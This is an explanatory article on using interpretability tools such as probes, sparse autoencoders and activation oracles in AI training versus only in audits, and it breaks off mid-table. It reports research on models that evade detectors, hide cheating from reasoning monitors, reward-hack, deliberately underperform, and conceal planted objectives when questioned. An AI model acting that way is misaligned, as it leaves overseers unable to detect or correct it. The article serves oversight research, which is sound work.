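# Using interpretability to train and run AI models, or only to analyse finished ones

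## What interpretability tools read, and where in a model's life they can be used

Interpretability is AI research that explains a model's behaviour by reading or changing its internal computation. The models here are mostly large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce more text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In analysis-only use, researchers examine a finished model to find out what it has learned. They can also use the tools to train or run a model, for example by counting a detector's reading towards the reward in training or using it to decide which outputs reach a user. Developers disagree about whether to use the tools in training, mainly because some argue that training a model on a tool's readings makes the tool less reliable.

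Nobody designs the inner workings of these models by hand. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau told Mounk that training strengthens a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. He described the study of trained networks as finding out what information a network holds and what it uses that information for. Most interpretability tools reveal only what information the network holds.

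### Activations and the tools that read them

While a model processes a text, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The units that compute them are called neurons. Activations are hard to interpret but easy to collect. According to Bau, neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of biological neurons, whereas a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes.

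Attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time ran into trouble early because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and the patterns overlap. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept people can name.

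The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one for falsehood, a researcher runs a set of true and false statements through the model, records the activations, and fits a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum comes out high for the false statements and low for the true ones. In symbols:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

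Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and w·h the sum of each activation times its weight. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. In an invented model with three neurons, a falsehood probe might have w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. A statement that produces h = (1.5, 0.5, 0.9) gives 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82, so the statement is probably false. A statement that produces h = (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) gives −1.5, and p is about 0.18. The third neuron has a weight of zero, so its activation doesn't affect p.

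Turning p into a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the true-positive rate (the share of bad cases the probe flags) and usually the false-positive rate (the share of good cases it flags). AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

A probe with a high AUC can still mislead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies falsehood in the examples, or a real trace of falsehood that the model never uses. Astral Codex Ten notes that a model might also store cats as pets and cats as metaphor in different directions, so a probe built from one set of contexts would miss the others. Some concepts don't lie along a straight line at all, and a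 single weighted sum captures a loop only in part. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects evidence that days of the week and months of the year form loops in activation space, and that historical years form smooth curves.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name a property before it can look for it. It is a second network that takes in the activations of one layer and learns to rebuild them from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any one time. *An Introduction to SAEs and their Variants for Mech Interp* describes training it for both accurate reconstruction and sparsity. A common loss (the number that training reduces) is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|, where h is the layer's activations, ĥ is the rebuilt version, the fᵢ are the entries of the long list, and λ sets how hard training pushes those entries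 towards zero. People, or other models, then try to name each entry by looking at the texts that make it large.

Sparse autoencoders looked very promising in 2023 and less so two years later. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams got different maps of the same model, and that a feature apparently meaning "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection to religion. For practical jobs like lie detection, the autoencoders generally failed to beat simpler methods. They may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using the ordinary neurons in its MLP layers (the blocks between its attention layers) as using sparse autoencoders. Sparsity was a large part of what the autoencoders offered, though a sparse description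 isn't necessarily a meaningful one.

Steering changes a model's activations, which can help show what the model uses. A researcher finds a direction v that separates, for example, angry text from neutral text, and adds a multiple of it to the activation h as the model runs: h′ = h + αv. Subtracting the part of h that lies along v removes the concept, and capping that part limits it. If the output changes, the direction has some effect on the model's behaviour. Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, used sparse autoencoders to break existing steering vectors for the early language model GPT-2 XL into features. A single anger feature worked better than the original anger vector. Results for a wedding vector were mixed, and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it steered slightly worse than the original.

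The newest tool on this list is the activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model playing Taboo, which has to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identifies both the aim of the game and the secret word from that model's activations. More varied training data made the oracles consistently better. They are hard to evaluate, though, because an oracle can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). In that case, it adds nothing to reading the transcript.

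### From pretraining to deployment

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The network predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the weights (the strengths of the network's connections) to reduce the prediction error, or loss.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. In preference learning, people or another model compare answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. During deployment, users send their own text to the model. The weights normally stay fixed at this stage, though developers may later train on records of the conversations.

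### Where a tool can be connected

Developers can attach an interpretability tool at any of these stages. The stage affects how much pressure this puts on the model to change what the tool reads.

| Connection point | What developers do | Pressure to change what the tool reads |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Use readings to drop, add or reweight training texts | Little: the tool never scores the model in training, though texts it misses get through |
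| Labelling answers | Let a probe help decide which answer counts as better | Indirect: bad answers that the probe misses can end up as examples to follow |
| Reward | Add the reading to the reward in reinforcement learning | Repeated and possibly strong, but only through trial and error |
| Penalty in the loss | Add the reading to the loss and pass gradients through the probe | Direct, at every training step |
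| Changing activations in training | Add, remove or limit a direction while the weights are still changing | No score to improve, but the weights can adapt around the change |
| Monitoring | Read the running model and flag or block outputs | None, while flagged cases stay out of later training |
| Steering in use | Change activations in the deployed model | None on the weights, which stay fixed |
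| Analysis | Examine the finished model | None, unless developers retrain until the reading looks good |

The invented probe from above shows why the loss penalty is the most direct. A gradient lists how much a result would change if each number behind it moved a little. If the penalty equals p, its gradient with respect to the activations is p(1 − p)·w, which for the false statement comes to about (0.30, −0.15, 0). The optimiser works against that gradient, changing the weights so that the first activation falls and the second rises. The model might get there by no longer producing the falsehood, or it might keep producing it with the information now on the third neuron, where the probe has a weight of zero. The second outcome is detector evasion, in which the unwanted behaviour remains but the detector no longer registers it. This requires no intent. Astral Codex Ten compares the process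 to synaptic connections rearranging themselves, under a training signal that still favours the concept wherever it helps with the task. Only experiments can show which outcome is more common.

When a probe's score is used as a reward, no gradient passes through the probe. Training uses one number per answer and makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so a false answer that scores well becomes more frequent. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, a change inside the model can improve the score while the text stays the same. Some developers therefore run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, as it processes the text the trained copy has produced. Changes inside the trained copy can then affect the score only through the text, though the text can still drift towards whatever the probe misjudges.

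A term in the loss can also push a model to be easier to interpret. The blogger hisku, in *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, describes training a sparse autoencoder alongside the model and adding its reconstruction error to the loss, which penalises the model for activations the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. This approach can fail because a neuron that fires on exactly one arbitrary token type satisfies a sparsity measure perfectly without helping a person understand the model.

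The last row of the table also needs a qualification, because a team that audits a model, dislikes the result, retrains and audits again is selecting for models that pass. This pressure is far weaker than that of a loss penalty, because the team chooses among a handful of versions, while a penalty acts at every one of a very large number of steps. It is still one reason to keep a held-out tool, which plays no part in training and can serve as an independent check.

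Goodfire has publicly argued for connecting interpretability to training. Its *Intentional Design* describes this as a long-term aim, cites the company's work on reducing hallucinations (confident false statements) as a very early example, and says the aim is not to write neural networks by hand.

### Capability cost and predictability

Any of these connections can do damage through off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour or ability that nobody meant to cause. One such effect is capability cost, which is how much worse the model does at tasks its developers care about than it would without the intervention.

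Astral Codex Ten sketches how removing a concept from a finished model could damage the model's other abilities. If someone blocks the direction for "cat", the computation may instead use cats as a metaphor, or some odd description assembled from dogs. Blocking those too damages everything else that uses them. By the time the concept is 90% gone, the model may be useless. This is an argument, not a measurement, and the actual damage varies with the method.

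Predictability is how well developers can say beforehand what a model will do in situations they have not tested. Understanding part of a network doesn't guarantee predictability, as Hindustan Times notes in its report on recent interpretability research. A model can also become less predictable without becoming less capable. For example, training against a probe could leave every benchmark score unchanged but make the model harder to predict, because its developers can no longer infer much when the probe detects nothing.

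### How much the tools can read today

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of those explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in what the neuron did. That figure long set expectations for explaining single neurons. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the OpenAI project, had also co-written a 2020 paper that presented a neuron in the image model Inception v1 as a textbook case of polysemanticity because it fired for both cats and cars.

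On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that he and much of the field had misread this evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape. It also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a snail's shell. He uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the general pattern, in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The newsletter thezvi quotes his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A neuron's poles are, roughly, the two directions, positive and negative, in which it can respond. In the audit, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

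Cammarata argues that "deception" is a useful first label for what is probably a collection of finer mechanisms, and that mapping the whole network may be easier than isolating one fuzzy concept among unexplained neurons. If he is right, a deception probe would be detecting a mix of these mechanisms.

As thezvi warns, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that in GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points, too small to explain the gap, but the criteria also differ. The 2023 test measured whether a short automatic explanation could account for most of a neuron's behaviour, while "one main job" is a judgement that leaves room for offshoots.

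Some readers were euphoric, and one OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* also reported that OpenAI and Goodfire had discussed an acquisition or partnership. Specialists were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's number and Cammarata's need not contradict each other, since labelling a neuron reveals little about how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still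 to come.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His other concern, reported in the Hindustan Times, would apply even under a stricter definition. He accepts that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but worries that they will struggle to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could, in combination with a representation of socks, form part of a plan to take over the world. A complete set of neuron labels would not rule that out, because the dangerous meaning would come from the combination.

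## The proposal to use interpretability only for testing, and the replies

Many people in AI safety think developers should use interpretability to test models but should not train on its readings. They argue that every detector misses some cases, so a model rewarded for a low reading on a deception probe can earn the reward either by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways the probe misses. After such training, developers can't tell from a low reading which of these happened, so they have lost their independent check.

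Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Mowshowitz argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method behind it or on what an analysis of that method finds. He applies this rule to both a model's written reasoning and its activations. He was responding to an OpenAI paper in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to keep cheating without revealing it in that reasoning.

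Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares interpretability to a test set in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Machine learning researchers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without learning anything general. Amodei wants ordinary alignment methods to serve as the training set and interpretability as the test set. He advises developers to be "very hesitant" to train production models directly on features or circuits (groups of features that work together). This is narrower than Zvi's rule, since researchers could still try such training on models that nobody will deploy.

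### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 candidate models, 10% of which are deceptive. An audit flags 90% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones, and the developer discards every flagged model.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and discarded | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |

A model that passes the audit has about a 1.2% chance (10/865) of being deceptive, compared with 10% before the audit. The audit discards 13.5% of the candidates, and a third of those discarded are honest.

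Now suppose the developer trains every candidate against the same detector until it passes, and discards none. Let q be the share of deceptive models that this training makes honest. The others stay deceptive but the detector no longer flags them, so the remaining risk is 10% × (1 − q). At q = 50% the risk is 5%, more than four times the risk after the audit. Training leaves less risk than the audit only if q exceeds about 88%.

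To reach 88% overall, training would have to make about 98% of the flagged models honest, because ten of the 100 deceptive models pass from the start and a pass-or-fail penalty does not penalise them. A continuous probe score might improve some of those ten too, which would make the 88% slightly easier to reach.

MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), considers a similar case with more pessimistic numbers. In it, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. Of the aligned models, 90% pass a test, and 90% of the misaligned ones fail it. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the test instead, MacDermott thinks the chance is probably 10%,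 the same as with no test.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% depends on MacDermott's assumption that the test is easy to get around, so that a small change in the weights takes a misaligned model from failing to passing. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure what path training would take. In terms of the first example, he assumes that q, the value the two sides disagree about, is close to zero.

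He also gives an everyday example. Alice and Bob each want to give £1 million to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first one who can. Bob puts up a poster showing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past gets a chatbot to translate it. Both use the same test, but Bob's candidates have a chance to adapt to it.

### Adjusting training until the audit passes

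When a model fails an audit, real developers adjust the training and audit again, rather than drawing new models at random until one passes. MacDermott grants that this is a weak form of selection. Researchers routinely tune their methods to scores on held-back data and sometimes overfit to them, though he says this is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to the training data. Amodei likewise warns against using the test too many times in one production run, because each use leaks some information about it into training. His main proposal would also leak information this way, since he compares interpretability to an MRI that a doctor repeats after each round of treatment.

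The leak is slow because each pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. Twenty audits therefore leak at most 20 bits. A penalty in the loss, by contrast, produces a gradient with a separate number for every activation the probe reads, at every training step. Auditors who explain what they found leak more than one bit each time, but still far less than a gradient.

Even a test that catches most deceptive models can fail if the developer's whole approach is bad. If all 20 candidates are deceptive and each still has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one deceptive model passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A commenter on MacDermott's post argued that alignment ideas probably succeed or fail together, because either alignment is fairly easy and many of them work, or it is hard and almost none do. A long run of failed audits is therefore evidence against the whole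 approach, and a developer who publishes only the final pass hides that evidence.

Zvi argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model creates pressure to evade the monitor. He quotes a fable by the researcher Davidad, in which Frog blocks all gradients from reaching a model's written reasoning and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. OpenAI had similarly conceded that when its staff repair a training environment because a monitor caught a model cheating there, they may steer the model towards cheats the monitor can't catch, though they had found no evidence of this. Avoiding all such pressure would mean not even discarding a model that fails an audit, but an audit that can't change any decision is useless. The remaining practical advice is to use audit results sparingly and keep count of how often they influence training.

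### What to do after a failed audit

An audit doesn't improve a model, so a developer whose model fails still needs a way to get a better one. The worked example assumes that candidate models are cheap to produce, but a company may have only one, at the end of a very expensive training run. In the example, a flagged model has a 67% chance (90/135) of being deceptive, which leaves a one-in-three chance of a false alarm. A company with competitors close behind will be tempted to overrule the audit, or to keep patching the model until it passes.

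MacDermott wrote partly to answer the view that developers who detect misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector. He proposes a third option, which is to discard the model and train another one differently. Developers may not need to start from scratch. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that the next attempt's chance of success depends on how far back developers roll the training run and how much the audit taught them about the cause of the misalignment. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

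Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that researchers can use a detector to study ways of preventing or removing misalignment, by iterating against the detector or even training against it. The more robust the detector, the more useful this would be. Such research would break Zvi's rule as he states it, but it would not break Amodei's as long as nobody deploys the models.

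### The objection that all training uses proxies

Nanda objected in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that the rule singles out internals without good reason. All training optimises some measurable proxy for what developers want. If people rate answers, for example, training favours good answers and also answers that merely look good to the raters. The argument against training on a probe therefore applies to ordinary training too. Most developers still train on human ratings, but a few people accept the argument's conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers training on human ratings a uniquely terrible alignment technique for this reason.

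Nanda thinks a model's internals could also supply information that its outputs can't. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested may write the same text as a model that would behave well anyway. To reward only the second model, developers need a signal other than the text.

A partial precedent came up in the discussion under his post. In preference learning, developers often use a reward model, a network that scores answers. Its last step can be a weighted sum of final-layer activations, which is roughly a probe. Companies have trained against such models without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network, so it resembles a probe on a frozen copy more than a probe on the model in training.

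In a reply reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen says he thinks there is a principled reason to treat internals differently. Behaviour depends on a model's reasoning, which depends on its internal computation. If training on behaviour teaches a model to hide something, developers can still look for it in the written reasoning, and then in the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad readings disappear, they have no earlier stage to check.

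Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. Linear probes might break while non-linear probes or activation oracles keep working, and a probe for one concept might break while probes for others still work. He conceded that all of them might be fragile. Schoen's argument holds to the extent that the tools fail together, which researchers can measure.

Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test set. He wrote that he had no lie detector he trusted, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) was experimental and carried little weight. If the invented audit caught only 50% of deceptive models, a model that passed would be deceptive with probability 50/905, or 5.5%, and training would do better if q were above about 45%. But a detector that misses half of the deceptive models is also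 a poor one to train against. With a pass-or-fail penalty, training would have to make about 90% of the flagged models honest to reach that threshold.

Amodei described reliable detection of most model problems as a goal for 2027. So the hold-out argument is partly about protecting a check that developers hope to have later and could damage before it becomes reliable.

Some of the disagreement is about how companies behave. Schoen expects them to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes evasion, and he considers that burden of proof backwards. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily run such a test, and that researchers should prioritise finding out how dangerous these methods are. He would also want evidence that the method had failed to achieve its purpose or broken an important tool. He doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models (the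 most capable ones) would be good for safety, but he thinks researchers should find out.

### Making honesty the easier outcome

Nanda expects the result to depend on what else the training data require. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, tends to find the easiest way to do so. If a model can do well at a task only by misbehaving, a probe or a blocked direction has to withstand every workaround the optimiser finds. But if an honest approach does nearly as well, the probe only has to make evading it harder than being honest.

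Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "not fighting" gradient descent, and gives the example of a model that trains on maths solutions written in pirate-speak. The model gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To see what a training text would teach, Goodfire computes a score for each sparse autoencoder feature:

sᵢ = the average over all tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

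Here fᵢ is how active feature i is on a token, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations. A score far from zero means that training on the text would strongly affect that feature. In the pirate example, the affected features include maths, pirate style, and incidental habits such as starting a transition with "So".

Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails. The model still has to predict text written in pirate-speak, so it ends up representing the style some other way. The company says other algorithms can select what a model learns without this conflict, though so far mostly for relatively simple behaviours. It also agrees with its critics that naive training against a probe produces a model that evades the probe. But it cites its work on hallucinations, where a probe on a frozen copy of the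 model supplied the reward and could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

The selective approach depends on how much of the gradient the features explain. The filter misses whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, as well as any feature with a misleading label. Goodfire lists related problems as unsolved, including curved structures that linear tools miss and features whose meaning changes during training.

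Goodfire wants to replace what it calls "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training and start again. This is close to the process MacDermott defends. Goodfire objects that it is expensive and gives developers no way to steer training while it is under way. The evaluation's weak influence on the weights causes this lack of control, but it also keeps the evaluation informative. Goodfire acknowledges this tension and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, an idea it calls hypothetical until someone tests it thoroughly.

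### Frozen and retrained probes

A developer who trains against a probe can keep the probe fixed or refit it as the model changes. Nanda is more worried about refitting, for example every 100 training steps. The three-neuron probe from the previous section shows why. A model could escape that probe by moving the information about falsehood to the third neuron. If the developer keeps the probe fixed, a new one fitted after training will find the information there. If the developer refits the probe during training, the model is penalised for holding the information in the third neuron, and then anywhere else the refitted probe finds it. The model may stop producing falsehoods, or it may end up with a representation that no linear probe can read.

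One commenter questioned whether that last outcome is likely, because a model that has moved information from one linear direction to another might keep doing so, and each new probe would find it again. Nanda replied that repeatedly refitting the probe puts far more pressure on the model to make the information unreadable by any probe. A few days earlier, the same commenter had suggested that developers recompute the probe from labelled examples at every step and let gradients flow through the recomputation. Moving the information to another linear direction would then not help the model evade the probe, although encoding it non-linearly still could.

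There is a little evidence on refitting. In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, described in an appendix to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, periodically retraining the probes made no substantial difference to how often models ended up honest. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, cites this result. It counts against Nanda's guess that refitting would make the training more effective, but doesn't settle his main worry about whether new probes would still work on the model afterwards.

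### Rewards that cannot alter what the tool reads

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher interested in brain-like AI, accepts the hold-out argument as it applies to language models. His only exception is for interpretability so complete that no bad thoughts could go undetected, which he considers unlikely to be achieved. But in a February 2026 post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he argues that a differently built system could avoid the most obvious problem.

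Byrnes draws on the example of human compassion. People can feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing it. He infers that some innate reward in the brain responds to beliefs, so in a sense the brain already trains on a reading of its own internals. In his account, it can do this because beliefs and desires sit in different parts of the brain and are learned in different ways.

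In a simplified version, the appeal of a plan is v = u·b, where b is the pattern of beliefs that represents the plan and u is a list of learned weights. Reward changes u, while b changes as the system learns to predict the world. If a probe detects deception in b and lowers the reward, deceptive plans become less appealing to the system, but the reward puts no direct pressure on b to change. In a language model, however, the same weights produce both what the probe reads and what the model does, so training on the reward can change both.

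On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction, saying that even this was too simple. The system may already be able to form two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. The reward did not create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more frequent. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also earn a slightly better reward and lead, step by step, to one that avoids it entirely. Reinforcement learning in a language model has much the same weakness when no gradient passes through the probe. Byrnes still thinks his design is much less obviously doomed, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs.

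A commenter suggested implementing this with gradient routing, which restricts which parts of a network a given training signal can change. The probe's reward would then reach only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist in current models, and that separating them might reduce performance. Byrnes accepts that the whole approach may fail, and notes that human social instincts are less reliable than they seem in theory.

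### Conditions for training on internals

Two posts from 2026 propose replacing the flat prohibition with conditions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, published in April, tentatively favours training on some proxies, if they are strong and different from one another, and keeping others back for evaluation. It lists a few experiments in which a strong detector, or several different ones, made evasion harder to learn. It also argues that current models are already mostly aligned, so training has less concealed misbehaviour to reinforce. Readers who think deception is common in today's models should find that argument less persuasive.

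The April post also proposes an alternative to penalising whatever the detector flags. A second model could describe the misbehaviour in words, turn the description into a general principle, and train the first model to follow it. The author expects hidden misbehaviour to be less common with this method, because the principle also covers versions the detector would miss. The author is keener to use such methods on sloppy work and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) than on models that scheme against their developers, which the author thinks companies should probably just not deploy.

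*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, from July, proposes a different limit. It would let developers train on any proxy, including one based on the model's internals, as long as they keep some measures uncorrelated with that proxy for validation. Correlation can mean that two tools share blind spots, or that training against one also degrades the other. In the audit example, if a second audit had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, only one of the 100 deceptive models would pass both. A model that passed both would have a 0.12% chance of being deceptive, but the two audits would discard 18.7% of the candidates. If the second audit had exactly the same blind spots as the first, the risk would stay at 1.2%.

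On this view, training against probes is safer than training against written reasoning. Developers can hold out probes fitted on other layers or other data, and can fit new ones after training. But if reasoning moves out of the text, no monitor that reads text can detect it. People also rely on reading the written reasoning directly, whereas nobody reads raw activations.

A finding in the July post complicates the hold-out argument. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models, without using a probe in training, on coding tasks where copying the expected answer into the program earned the highest reward. General deception probes got much worse at spotting the cheating, with AUC falling from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Keeping a tool out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it still works afterwards. A new probe fitted to this kind of cheating reached an AUC of 1.00, so the information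 was still there, but developers could fit that probe only because they knew what to look for.

Adding a probe penalty didn't increase this drift in the experiments. The July author doesn't assume this holds in general, because a penalty, unlike ordinary training, rewards any drift that lowers the probe's score. The risk may be greater on tasks where honest solutions are hard to find.

### Goodfire's customers

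When Nanda defended research of this kind, one critic replied that they objected to Goodfire's plans, not to the research. The critic believed Goodfire planned to help frontier AI companies train on internals for money, which would remove the held-out check from the models where it matters most. Schoen's point about the burden of proof adds to this concern, because a company that sells a training method has little reason to look for ways the method damages other tools.

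Nanda doubted that selling the methods to frontier companies would work as a business. He counted about five possible customers, each able to rediscover the methods itself, and didn't expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million. He thought companies that fine-tune openly available models were a better market. After talking to Goodfire, he was also fairly sure that selling to frontier companies wasn't its main plan. One commenter called this a relief and said it wasn't yet clear who the customers would be. Another still didn't understand where investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from, if not from frontier training.

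He also argued that frontier companies would find it a "massive pain" to build the use of internals into their training systems, so they would do it only for a large benefit. A commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days of work, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying. It is also the version Goodfire has developed furthest. In July 2026, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, the company announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing its method of using probes as rewards. The talks between OpenAI and Goodfire that The Information reported in October are closer to what the critics feared, although a partnership could equally be for analysing finished models.

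## Auditing finished models

The case for reserving interpretability for testing depends on how much researchers find when they test models with it. Some researchers have measured this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Since 2025, Anthropic has also used interpretability to examine its own models before release, but in those audits nobody knows the right answer in advance.

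### An auditing game with human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective, and then to conceal that objective when questioned. Four teams tried to work out the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

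The result shows that auditors can sometimes find a concealed objective, but not how much interpretability helped them. Marks and colleagues also used two methods that don't require reading the model's activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In the other, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. Either method can reveal information that the model learned in training but avoids revealing when it answers as the assistant.

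The training data may also have helped the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues used a method from Marks and colleagues, which plants a behaviour by training a model on documents that describe it. They found these models easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. If the same is true of the model in the game, the success rate of three out of four is closer to a best case than a typical result.

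Separating these contributions would require repeating the game many times and changing one tool at a time. Human teams can't do that, because they can play only until they learn the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents working on the same model. In a different game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Text alone is therefore not always enough, although this result doesn't show that interpretability would have done better.

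### An automated auditor with one tool at a time

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make this comparison on many models. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

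The team taught each behaviour in two ways. For half of the models, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. For the other half, they used 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The resulting models often admitted their behaviour when asked, which made them unrealistically easy to audit, so the team also trained them not to confess. The milder version of this training had the model imitate replies that revealed nothing, and the stricter version also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two versions of the training against confessing.

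The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, running as an agent. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the audit 16 times for each target in each of 13 tool configurations.

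Counting an audit as successful if any of ten guesses is right is lenient, because in a real audit nobody could tell the developer which guess was right, and an auditor required to name ten suspicions would also name ten for a harmless model. But Sheshadri and colleagues argue that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of one, so a developer could test the guesses one by one.

The auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. All three are black-box tools, which use only the target's text and not its activations. In each, a second model writes many varied prompts, runs the target on them and returns the results to the auditor. The same sampling methods without the second model scored about 35%, no better than chat.

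The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed results. Two steer the target, one towards honesty and one along a direction derived from prompts that draw out confessions. The other three are a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens. The logit lens decodes a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to show which tokens the model would predict at that point.

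| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change in success from white-box tools (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
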